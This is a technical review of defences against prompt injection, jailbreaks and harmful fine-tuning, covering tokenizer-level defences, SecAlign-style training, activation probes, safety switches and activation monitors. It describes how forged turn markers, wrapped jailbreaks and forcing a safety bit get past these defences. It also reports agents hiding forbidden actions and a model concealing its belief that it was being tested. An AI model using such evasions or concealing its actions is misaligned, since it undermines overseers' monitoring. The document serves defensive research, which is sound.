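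The method does not measurably reduce accuracy on ordinary tasks. Average accuracy on sentiment classification, logical entailment and question answering was 89.1 percent before and 88.9 percent after. Every clean prompt produced exactly the same tokens under both methods, so the tokens cannot explain the difference, which Yang, Jang and Lim trace to one model whose computations vary slightly from run to run.

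### Why most of the attack survives

Yang, Jang and Lim tested the effect on attacks by placing the same injected instruction behind different kinds of marker. They used five open-weight models, with a system message that contained a description of the task and nothing about untrusted text.

| Marker before the injected instruction | Attack success, ordinary tokenization | Attack success, nameless tokenization |
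| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled turn marker | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

A defence can completely stop a forged user turn from using real control tokens and still leave most of the attack working. The instruction succeeded 62.4 percent of the time with no marker, 92.8 percent behind a marker made of ordinary characters, and 99.9 percent behind real control tokens. The marker's appearance added 30.4 percentage points, and its reserved number added only 7.1. With a differently worded instruction, the reserved numbers gave no advantage on average. Nameless tokenization guarantees which numbers reach the model, but the model can still treat text that looks like the start of a new turn as a real one.

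Forged system turns became more successful under the defence, probably because it changed where the instruction appeared. With real control tokens, the instruction sat in a separate system turn. Without them, the same words became part of the user's turn, which chat models are trained to follow. The effect varied greatly between models. Success rose from 25.7 to 90.9 percent on Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 100 to 71.3 percent on Qwen3.8-27B.

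A forged tool result relies much more on the real marker, since little else indicates that a passage in the user's message came from a tool. However, only two of the five models had a tool role to forge. Nearly all of the improvement came from Qwen, where the attack's success rate fell from 66.2 to 14.5 percent. The other model, Ministral 3 8B, was already resistant to the attack.

The guarantee helps more when the prompt also contains a defence. Yang, Jang and Lim added one sentence instructing the models to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it. On Llama 3.1 8B, injected instructions with no marker then succeeded 4.1 percent of the time, but those behind a forged user turn succeeded 98.3 percent of the time. The forged boundary made these instructions appear to come from outside the message that the sentence covered. Nameless tokenization lowered the success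 rate for forged user turns to 50.0 percent on Llama and from 99.0 to 23.3 percent on Ministral. It also lowered the success rate for forged tool results on Qwen from 53.4 to 0.7 percent. It made no useful difference on GPT-OSS-20B, which followed almost every injected instruction regardless of the system message.

### Training the model to treat data as data

The remaining attacks depend on how the model interprets text, so stopping them requires changing the model. StruQ was an early attempt to combine such a change with one at the tokenizer. It reserves new tokens to separate the instruction from the data, and deletes any text in the data that spells one of them. The filter repeats until it finds nothing to delete, because removing one match can join the text on either side into another.

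StruQ then fine-tunes a base model on ordinary instruction examples, half of them unchanged. In the other half, Chen, Piet and colleagues added a stray instruction to the data in any example that had some, sometimes behind fake separators, and kept the answer to the original instruction as the target. Before this training, hand-written attacks succeeded up to 96 percent of the time on models from the Llama and Mistral families. Afterwards, none succeeded more than 2 percent of the time. Attacks optimised by an algorithm using the model's internals still succeeded 58 percent of the time on Llama, down from 97 percent, and 56 percent on Mistral, down from 99 percent. The quality of ordinary replies hardly changed. Llama's win rate against a reference model went from 67.2 to 67.6 percent, and Mistral's went from 80.0 to 78.7 percent.

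Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trace the weakness to the training objective. StruQ raises the probability of the right answer but doesn't directly lower the probability of obeying the injection. For a classifier with two categories, doing one does the other. A language model has a vast number of possible replies, so an answer to the injected instruction can stay likely while the right answer becomes more likely too. SecAlign therefore uses preference training, such as DPO, on pairs of replies to the same injected input x. The preferred reply y⁺ answers the real instruction, and the rejected reply y⁻ answers the injected one. The DPO loss is

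L = −log σ( β log [p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here p₀ is the model before this training, β is a constant that sets the scale, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻ than it was under p₀. After this training, hand-written attacks failed every time, and in most cases optimised attacks succeeded less than 10 percent of the time.

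This training barely changes scores on standard benchmarks. *SecPO* (2026) measured a later version, Meta-SecAlign, on six tests of instruction following, science and mathematics. The average score went from 46.9 to 47.3 percent on Llama 3.1 8B and from 88.9 to 88.4 percent on the much stronger Qwen3.6-27B. *SecPO* also reports that a recipe that trains on injections generated to defeat the model gives better security against adaptive attacks.

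ASIDE works one step after the tokenizer, at the point where token numbers become embeddings. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use the usual embedding for a token in the instructions and a rotated version for the same token in the data. The rotation splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so data tokens keep the same relations to one another. The application labels each part of the input as instruction or data according to its source, and nothing in a document can change its label. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned the altered models on about 52,000 examples that contained no attacks. Averaged over six models, attack success fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one set of injections and from 45.6 to 28.1 percent on another. When they gave only the injected words the unrotated embeddings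 of instructions, the model followed the injection nearly twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation itself provided much of the protection.

Zverev and colleagues report little loss of quality, but later results conflict with this. When Yang, Jang and Lim tested a released ASIDE model, its accuracy on clean inputs was 74.7 percent, compared with 86.1 percent for a counterpart from the same base model and training run. No attack on the ASIDE model succeeded more than 0.3 percent of the time, so there was almost nothing left for nameless tokenization to prevent. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports a better balance in its own ASIDE model, with an attack success rate of 8.7 percent and a score of 89.6 percent for following legitimate instructions, but the model became worse at calling tools. Part of the disagreement may come from how quality was measured. Zverev and colleagues tested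 whether models followed instructions and whether a judge preferred their replies, and these tests could miss a loss of precision on short factual tasks.

Combining defences can also make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. Yang, Jang and Lim tested nameless tokenization on a model trained with another method, which adds a learned vector to data embeddings instead of rotating them. The success rate of forged user turns fell from 26.0 to 2.0 percent, but the success rate of forged system turns rose from 20.6 to 63.2 percent.

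Attack success rates also don't show whether a defence makes a model skip text it should process. A model can avoid following an injected instruction by processing it as data or by skipping it, and both count as a successful defence. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes the two. In one example, the model has to list the universities in a document that contains a planted question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers the question outputs "California", one that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that skips it leaves Stanford out.

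Hermon and colleagues define security as the percentage of cases in which the model doesn't carry out the planted instruction, and fidelity as the percentage in which it doesn't skip the text. SecAlign raised the security of Llama 3.1 8B from 50.9 to 99.3 percent but lowered its fidelity from 92.3 to 73.9 percent. None of the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting they tested scored high on both.

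Some of the security from training therefore comes from the model ignoring suspicious text. That may be acceptable in an assistant that summarises email, but it is a serious fault in a translator, which must translate a sentence even if it is a command. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) similarly finds that this kind of training can teach models shortcuts associated with false refusals and poorer results on harmless inputs. Nameless tokenization avoids this problem because it passes every character to the model, but the model can still obey commands in the text.

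### One text, many token sequences

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. A developer starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large collection of text, adding each merged piece to the vocabulary. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so a given text always produces the same sequence of tokens, which researchers call the canonical tokenization.

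Other token sequences can spell the same text. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a vocabulary that contains "revolution" as one token but also "re", "v", "ol", "ution" and every single letter. The model could receive the word as one token, as four, or as ten. A ten-letter word can be cut in 512 ways, although a cut is valid only if all its pieces are in the vocabulary, and the number of valid cuts grows exponentially with the length of the text. Models are trained almost entirely on the canonical sequences.

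Models can nevertheless read other tokenizations of a text fairly well. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models randomly chosen tokenizations of English prompts from 20 benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 7B retained 93.4 percent of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 8B 87.7 percent and OLMo 2 7B 73.1 percent. Base models did much worse and often produced misspelled nonsense. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model understand the text but treat the odd tokens as spelling mistakes. Base models imitate the mistakes, whereas chat models have learned to reply fluently whatever the user's message looks like.

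Unusual tokenizations can also weaken a model's refusals, as Renato Geh and colleagues showed in 2025.

The direct remedy is to convert the token numbers back into text and tokenize it again. Since the tokenizer is deterministic, all sequences that spell the same text then become the same canonical sequence. A service that accepts only text gets this protection automatically. A service that accepts token numbers has to add the step, and it should use a tokenizer that can't produce control tokens from text. Otherwise, retokenizing could turn harmless characters into real control tokens.

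Re-tokenization also refers to a different defence, which breaks tokens into smaller pieces to disrupt harmful instructions. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested it on GPT-4o with texts written in four simple ciphers. The defence reduced the share of harmless texts that the model deciphered exactly from 48 to 32 percent, and the share of harmful requests from 42 to 23 percent. The share of harmful answers barely changed, going from 47 to 48 percent. So the defence made the model less useful without stopping it from writing out harmful answers. The experiment used ciphers rather than unusual tokenizations, so it isn't evidence against converting input to the canonical form.

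Another approach is to vary tokenization during training so that the model becomes less sensitive to it. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on questions about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was 94 percent on canonical input. It fell by 29.8 points on random tokenizations, and it fell to 6.1 percent when an algorithm searched for the most damaging ones. After fine-tuning on randomly chosen tokenizations, accuracy under that search was 69.6 percent, with no loss on canonical input and no extra computation when the model runs.

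The result depended on how they chose the random versions. An existing method, StochasTok, splits a token in two and then may split the halves again. It can't produce "re", "vol", "ution" unless "revol" or "volution" is also in the vocabulary, so training never covers some of the sequences an attacker could use. Steger and colleagues instead drew evenly from all sequences at a chosen distance from the canonical one, which gave better protection against the search. For a simplified model with one layer, they also derived an upper limit γ on how much changing the tokenization can alter the output:

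γ = c √k

Here k is the number of changes an attacker may make, and c depends on the model's weights. If c stays the same, quadrupling k only doubles the limit. The experiments measured whether answers were correct, so they don't establish that the same training would protect refusals.

Robustness also varies by language. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three chat models on six tasks in 27 languages. Random tokenizations reduced performance by an average of nearly 24 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4 percent for Qwen3 8B and 9.9 percent for Gemma 3 12B. English held up comparatively well, while languages that the tokenizer already splits into many pieces per word were more sensitive. Most of the gap remained when they used only alternatives of almost the same length as the canonical version, so longer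 input isn't the main cause. They didn't measure refusals, but if refusals follow the same pattern, a developer who tests them only in English will miss the weakest cases.

Ghosh and Jyothi then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on English science questions, using up to 30 tokenizations of each. Averaged across all the languages, accuracy on random tokenizations rose from 71.8 to 74.8 percent. Accuracy on canonical input also rose, from 78.3 to 81.8 percent, so the relative loss was 8.5 percent before training and 8.6 percent after, although they call the training an effective remedy. Fine-tuning on the canonical version repeated 30 times gave 73.7 percent on random tokenizations. Varying the tokenization therefore added only about one point, and most of the gain came from better performance on the task. Steger and colleagues found a much larger effect, perhaps because ordinary fine-tuning had made their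 small model unusually fragile.

### Who can go around the tokenizer

Anyone able to submit token numbers directly can bypass all protections at the tokenizer. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing models, points out that hosted models usually accept only text. Some token sequences can't arise from any text, so an experiment that feeds them straight into the model can overstate the danger to a hosted service. For example, the tokenizer may merge characters at the end of a user's message with the characters that follow, producing different tokens from the ones an attacker planned. Earlier tools missed these merges because they checked the attacker's text in isolation. The toolbox checks the whole conversation and keeps only sequences that a user could produce by typing.

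People who run an open-weight model on their own computers completely control the token numbers, but this matters less for prompt injection than for most other threats, because the person running the model is usually the intended victim and wants the protection to work. The attacker controls only the text of a document. Nameless tokenization therefore works as well on a downloaded model as on a hosted one, as long as every part of the application builds its prompts the same way.

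Someone who wants harmful answers from their own copy of a model can skip the conversion to canonical form and submit any token sequence they like. The effects of training on random tokenizations would remain in the weights, but anyone able to train the model further could undo them, as they could with refusal training.

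## Safety switches and probes in the middle layers

A language model's middle layers represent what a text means, so harm is easier to recognise there than in token IDs. But these layers have no natural chokepoint. Although the upper half of Llama 3.1 8B gets all its input from the residual stream after layer 16, that stream holds 4,096 numbers for every token, or about 4 million for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The same information can be present at many positions and in several directions of each vector, so if a safety measure erases one copy, later layers can often rebuild it from the others.

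This may be why edits in the middle of a model tend to have weak effects. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026), editing the vectors at early and middle layers barely changed how toxic the next ten tokens were. In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (2025), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested two methods that train edits to internal vectors, and jailbreaks still succeeded at high rates. They attribute this to a curved boundary between jailbreaks and harmless prompts, which a linear edit can't follow.

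Some researchers have responded by building a narrow place into the model. Others leave the model as it is and only read its vectors.

### A single safety bit

Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, inserted a new module halfway up Llama 3.2 1B, a chat model with about 1 billion weights. The module starts with an encoder, an attention layer that runs in both directions, so the vector for the first word of a prompt can take account of the last word. A linear map then turns the vector at each position into a handful of scores. The first score, z₀, sets the safety bit s:

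s = 1 if z₀ > 0, otherwise s = 0

A 1 is the signal for the upper layers to answer, and a 0 is the signal to refuse. The other scores set the probabilities of extra bits, which are meant to carry the content of the request. A second linear map converts the whole code back into vectors. The upper layers read these vectors through an added attention step, with queries from the ordinary residual stream and keys and values from the code.

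Feng and colleagues trained the system in two stages. They first froze the original model and trained the encoder to classify 36,000 prompts, half of them safe. The loss also pushed the probability of each extra bit towards one half, to keep the encoder from packing too much information into them. They then froze the encoder and the lower layers and trained the rest on 9,000 harmless prompts. Each prompt appeared once with a helpful answer and the bit set to 1, and once with a stock refusal and the bit set to 0. Since the prompts were identical, the model could only use the bit to determine which reply to give.

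When the model runs, it draws the extra bits at random without using the prompt, so they can't carry the prompt's content as the paper's abstract says they do. Feng and colleagues found that different draws changed the wording of a poem but not the answer to a question about the capital of France. The content must reach the upper layers some other way, presumably through the residual stream that supplies the queries. The safety bit is therefore a switch that the upper layers have learned to respond to, and most of the information in the prompt bypasses it.

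Feng and colleagues tested the switch on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones.

| Setting | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit set by the encoder | 32.4–32.8% | 99.5% |
| Bit forced to 1 | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit forced to 0 | 0% | 100% |

The upper layers follow the bit reliably, but the encoder often sets it wrongly. For example, the model refused a harmless programming question about how to kill a Python process. The encoder separated safe from unsafe prompts almost perfectly on held-out prompts similar to its training data. But its safe training examples came from a general collection of instructions, which probably included few harmless prompts with alarming words.

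The abstract reports an attack success rate of 0 to 0.7 percent, which holds for two of the three sets of harmful questions. Feng and colleagues asked each set in four styles. On the third set, the rate reached 3.8 percent in three of the styles and about 20 percent in the fourth, which adds a suffix to the question. Plain fine-tuning of the original model on the helpful answers did better against the suffix, at 5.8 percent. Across all sets and styles, their method averaged 2.2 percent, compared with 24.1 percent for the original model. Much of this improvement may come from a general tendency to refuse, since the model also refuses two thirds of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

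General ability also fell, with accuracy dropping from 46.2 to 41.7 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 36.1 to 24.0 percent on school mathematics. Feng and colleagues partly blame their training data, which contained no mathematics. But the fine-tuned version was trained on the same helpful answers and still scored 33.6 percent in mathematics, so most of the loss probably comes from the new module or the paired training.

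Whoever runs the model can set the safety bit. Forcing it to 1 roughly restores the original model, which refused fewer than half of the harmful prompts, and requires no training. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the risk and recommend access controls on the bit, which only the provider of a hosted model can enforce. In an open-weight model, a safety bit is even easier to remove than refusal training.

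### Neurons that stand for concepts

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, placed their bottleneck after the last layer of Llama 3 8B. They replaced the usual final hidden state with two groups of neurons side by side. They trained each neuron in one group to respond to a named concept, such as sport or business. The other group had no labels, because no list of concepts could cover everything a model needs to write text. The scores for the next token then come from both groups:

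z = W [c, u]

Here c holds the concept neurons and u the unlabelled ones. Since u can also encode the concepts, the model may not use c at all. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict the concept from u, and trained u to make the classifier's predictions no better than chance. In a test with 14 categories of encyclopedia text, forcing a concept neuron to a high value produced text on that concept 76 percent of the time with this extra training and 21 percent without it. This is direct evidence that information will bypass a bottleneck if training leaves another route open.

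The safety experiment used a chatbot with four concept neurons. Two detected harmless and harmful requests, and two steered the reply towards harmless or toxic text. Detection was 99.96 percent accurate on the test set, and steering worked 91 percent of the time. The experiment didn't test resistance to jailbreaks, so these figures aren't comparable with the attack results for *Safe Transformer*. Both designs share the problem of control, because the operator can turn up the toxic neuron as easily as the harmless one. Text quality also varied. Perplexity nearly doubled on restaurant and shop reviews, from 6.6 to 13.0, but fell slightly on the encyclopedia text.

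### Reading without changing anything

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. It reads the activations without changing them, so later layers can't undo its result. Probing is also easier than editing because a probe needs to find only one trace of harm, while an edit has to remove every trace.

Jailbreak prompts seem to leave such traces. *JBShield* (2025) compared harmful prompts, jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and found that harmful prompts and jailbreaks activate a similar toxic concept in the models. Jailbreaks also activate a second concept, which shifts the model from refusing to complying. The words closest to the toxic concept included "illegal" in Llama 3 8B but "Sorry" and "cannot" in Llama 2 7B, so a probe on Llama 2 might detect that the model is about to refuse rather than that the prompt is harmful.

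The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the vector h at token t by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

pₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

The probe's designer has to choose which layer to read. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, first computed a direction for each layer:

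w ∝ S⁻¹ (m₁ − m₀)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average vectors for unsafe and safe prompts, and S measures how widely the vectors spread within each group. They then trained a probe on the layer whose direction best separated the two groups. With 500 labelled prompts per subject and models of at most 3 billion weights, the probes had F1 scores above 0.90 on finance, regulation and law. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. Scores fell to about 0.75 on social media and to between 0.70 and 0.75 on veiled hate speech, where harm rarely shows in particular words. A probe may not need training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

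In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Anthropic's Claude models to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They joined the vectors from all layers into one long input, and the probe got worse each time they used fewer layers. This seems to conflict with the finding that a single layer is enough, but Ermellino and colleagues mostly classified ordinary prompts, whereas Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on jailbreaks while allowing it to flag only 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations.

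Their probe gives a score at every token while the model is still writing, so one odd token could stop a harmless reply. To prevent this, they averaged the raw scores over a sliding window of M = 16 tokens before converting them to a probability:

z̄ₜ = (1/M) Σₖ (w · hₜ₋ₖ + b), for k = 0 to M − 1

If one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −2 each, the token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9 percent, but the average over the 16-token window, about −1.4, gives 20 percent. In deployment, an exponential moving average replaces the window because it stores only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

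Labels posed another difficulty, since each covers a whole exchange. Two exchanges can share a harmless opening and differ only later, when one turns dangerous. An ordinary loss would then push the probe towards a probability of 50 percent throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the loss at each token by

aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Tokens at which the probe sees no harm hardly count, so it can safely rate the opening as harmless. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily. The averaging and the weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

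The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the vectors. In a model with 46 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers at each layer, reading all the vectors takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with two text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. The probe missed about 1.4 percent of attacks, which was better than the smaller classifier and almost as good as the larger one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers, which takes more compute. The probe's ranking of the exchanges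 agreed less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. The people who wrote these attacks weren't trying to evade the probe, so this test doesn't measure how well it would resist someone who was. Attackers have directly targeted Anthropic's full classifier system, which uses such a probe as its first stage.

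### What the last token hides

Many probes read only the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins. Attention lets that position draw on everything before it, so it seems a natural place for a single check. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained such probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts in three models, then tested them on new harmful requests, both plain and wrapped in jailbreak templates such as role play.

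| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain requests detected, last token | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Wrapped requests detected, last token | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts flagged, last token | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Wrapped requests detected, whole sequence | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts flagged, whole sequence | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

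The wrapping hid many requests that the probes would have caught in plain form. A stricter threshold would not have solved this, because the probes already flagged between 23 and 36 percent of the harmless prompts. A bigger probe would not have solved it either. Each probe first compresses the vector to 64 numbers, and raising this to 1,024 helped a little on Llama but lowered detection on OLMo from 63.6 to 55.7 percent.

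In 279 of the missed prompts, Doda could locate the original request inside the wrapper by matching its tokens. The same probe detected harm in every case when it read those tokens. By the end of the prompt, the wrapper had moved the vector away from the direction the probe had learned. If a system uses such a probe to trigger refusals, a miss at the last token means the safeguard never starts.

Taking the highest score at any token flagged every jailbreak but also every harmless XSTest prompt, so it is not a solution. That result may overstate the difficulty, because Doda's probes were trained only on last tokens and their scores at other tokens were never calibrated. Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, trained their probes across the whole exchange and penalised confident false alarms.

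Doda instead modelled how the vectors change over the course of the user's message. The method compresses each vector to 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. Each is a statistical model in which a sequence moves between a small number of hidden states, here two, and each state tends to produce certain vectors. A new prompt's score is

s = (1/T) [log p_harm(z₁ … z_T) − log p_harmless(z₁ … z_T)]

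T is the number of tokens, and the score is high when the harmful model fits the sequence better. The method caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the last-token probe had missed on Llama, 106 of 118 on Mistral and 310 of 328 on OLMo. It also flagged fewer harmless prompts than the probe, though both were trained on the same plain examples. Doda presents the method as a way to diagnose failures, not as a finished defence. He has yet to test it against attackers who adapt to it or on jailbreaks of controlled length.

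### A probe that switches safety weights on

A probe can also control an intervention. In *SafeRI*, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a probe this way in models that take both images and text. The encoder in *Safe Transformer* sets its bit from the prompt and keeps it for the whole reply, but SafeRI makes a new decision at every token because a reply can start out harmless and turn harmful.

A linear probe reads the final hidden state and estimates whether the reply is about to become unsafe. If the probability is above 0.8, it switches on a small set of extra weights in five middle layers:

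W′ = W + g · c · B A

W is an original weight matrix, A and B are two thin matrices that hold the safety training, c is a fixed scale, and g is 1 when the switch is on and 0 when it is off. When g is 0, the model computes exactly what the original model would. The model has already computed the current token's scores by the time the probe produces a reading, so the extra weights take effect from the next token. They stay on for eight tokens, and each new alarm restarts the count.

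Ma and colleagues trained the extra weights on unsafe replies that they had cut off just before the first clearly risky token. They replaced the rest of each reply with a sentence such as "I should stop here" and a safe continuation. The probe learned to detect the cut point. In a separate test, they paired safe and unsafe answer openings for the same prompts. The probe detected 92 percent of the unsafe openings, and 88.5 percent of the openings it flagged were unsafe, so it was responding to the answer and not only to the prompt.

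On Qwen3.5-9B, SafeRI raised the average safety score from 86.6 to 88.9, while general ability on image tasks fell from 67.9 to 67.6. Leaving the extra weights on all the time raised safety slightly more, to 89.4, but general ability fell to 60.4 and the XSTest score fell from 90.5 to 81.3, whereas SafeRI left the XSTest score unchanged. Switching therefore helps mostly by avoiding harm to ordinary answers. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* also supports switching. Among its edits to Mistral 7B, the one that a classifier switched on gave the lowest toxicity score, 28.6, compared with 31.4 for a constant edit at the last layer.

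The safety gains on three other models were smaller, between 0.7 and 1.2 points, and Llama 3.2 Vision's XSTest score fell from 89.6 to 85.5. Ma and colleagues also chose the threshold and the eight-token window using benchmarks from the main evaluation, which probably inflates the results a little. With a window of 12 tokens, the safety gain on Qwen3.5-9B disappeared. The position of the extra weights mattered less. Placing them in five middle layers or in the last five gave the same safety gain, and placing them in the first five gave about three quarters as much. Trained weights in the middle of a model can therefore redirect a reply, even though simpler edits there often fail.

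### Monitoring what a model doesn't write

Developers now also use internal activity to look for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as an agent hiding a forbidden action. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes are the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring, beneath a language-model reviewer. Anthropic considers this work more urgent than before because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only their text may miss more (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

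A probe detects only what its designers trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended tool. One language model turns an internal vector into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the auditors checked these findings with other methods.

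Lindsey considers it urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's internal activity. Whoever runs a model can leave out a probe, and a customer's fine-tuning may weaken one that is kept. Asif and Amiri found that harmful fine-tuning can rotate the directions associated with refusal, so a provider would probably have to retest its probes on every customer's model.

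## The final hidden state

A provider that fine-tunes models for customers could try to keep some of the model's internal activations fixed during training. Later layers can rebuild whatever a constraint in the middle of the model removes, but only multiplication by the unembedding matrix follows the final hidden state.

Lu and colleagues used this property to build a defence called Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR). Their stress tests had shown that harmful training could get around limits on the weights, the update directions and the average drift across layers. They argue that it cannot bypass the final hidden state in the same way, because although many settings of the weights can lead to the same harmful reply, all of them must produce a state that points towards the vectors of the harmful tokens. They therefore call this state a geometric bottleneck.

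### A model with three tokens

The argument is easy to check by hand in a small model. Suppose the final hidden state has two numbers instead of 4,096, and the unembedding matrix holds vectors for three tokens: "Sorry" (2, 0), "Sure" (0, 2) and "The" (1, 1). A harmful prompt leaves the original model in the state h = (2, 0.5). The inner products give "Sorry" a score of 4, "Sure" a score of 1 and "The" a score of 2.5. At a temperature of 1, softmax gives "Sorry" a probability of 79 percent, "Sure" 4 percent and "The" the rest.

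Harmful fine-tuning moves the state for the same prompt to (0.5, 2), which raises the probability of "Sure" to 79 percent. Many different weight changes could have produced this state. But "Sure" scores higher than "Sorry" only when the second number in the state is larger than the first, so any change to the layers that produces the harmful opening must also change the state.

This holds only while the token vectors stay fixed, as Lu and colleagues assume. If training swapped the vectors for "Sorry" and "Sure", the original state would produce "Sure" without moving. A provider can prevent this by excluding the unembedding matrix from training.

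### Anchoring the state

Before a customer's training begins, the provider runs the original model on a few harmful prompts, which Lu and colleagues call safety anchors, and stores the final hidden state at the last token of each. During training, it runs the changing model on the same prompts and penalises the squared distance from the stored states:

L_safe = (1/K) Σᵢ ‖h(xᵢ) − h₀(xᵢ)‖²

Here K is the number of anchors, xᵢ is an anchor prompt, h₀ is the stored state and h is the current one. The training then minimises

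L = L_task + λ · L_safe

where L_task is the usual loss on the customer's examples and λ is 50 in the main experiments. The provider doesn't need to know which of the customer's examples are harmful.

In the three-token model, both numbers in the state changed by 1.5, so the squared distance is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5 and the penalty is 50 × 4.5 = 225. The same change lowers the loss on the token "Sure" by only 3, from 3.24 to 0.24. Even if the customer's data contained the anchor prompt, minimizing the combined loss would change each number by less than 0.02, and "Sorry" would still have a probability of 78 percent.

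The penalty applies to movement in any direction, including one that would make the model safer. A state of (4, 1) would raise the probability of "Sorry" to 95 percent, but it would incur a penalty of 212.5. SBR therefore preserves the original model's behaviour, including its faults, and "Sure" still has a 4 percent chance each time someone asks. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't make an unaligned model safe.

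Lu and colleagues call the penalty a mean squared error, but their formula does not divide the sum by the number of entries in the state, as a mean squared error normally would. This matters for replication because, for Llama 3.1 8B, dividing would make the penalty 4,096 times weaker at the same λ.

Penalties of this kind are older than SBR. *SLDR* (2026) describes a method called LDIFS, which penalises the distance between the internal representations of the original and fine-tuned models so that fine-tuning doesn't erase what the model already knows. SBR's contribution is to measure the distance only on harmful prompts and only at the last vector before the scores.

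### Tests on mixed data

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic, solving school mathematics problems and following open-ended instructions. One-tenth of the customer's data was again harmful, and they trained on it for 20 epochs. They then asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions. DeepAlign, one of the rival defences, is their name for the constraint Qi and colleagues proposed on the first five tokens.

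| Defence | Harmful score, average of four tasks | Task accuracy, average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.70 | 78.07 |
| Booster | 62.33 | 73.66 |
| Vaccine | 62.53 | 73.34 |
| Lisa | 52.45 | 73.50 |
| DeepAlign | 25.10 | 76.04 |
| SBR | 5.68 | 78.17 |

SBR's harmful score stayed between 5.1 and 6.2 on all four tasks. Accuracy fell by less than one point on each of the sentiment, news and mathematics tasks. It rose by two points on the open-ended task, but that test had only 105 prompts, so the gain amounts to two prompts. SBR uses 7 percent more compute in training but adds none when the model is writing, unlike methods that edit the final hidden state at that stage.

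DeepAlign lost only about 1.5 points on each of the two classification tasks, but it lost ten on the open-ended task and gained five on mathematics. These results fit poorly with Lu and colleagues' argument that a constraint on output probabilities hurts tasks with single-token answers, such as classification. The methods more likely differ because DeepAlign constrains the replies to the customer's own examples, most of which are harmless, while SBR applies its penalty only to separate harmful prompts.

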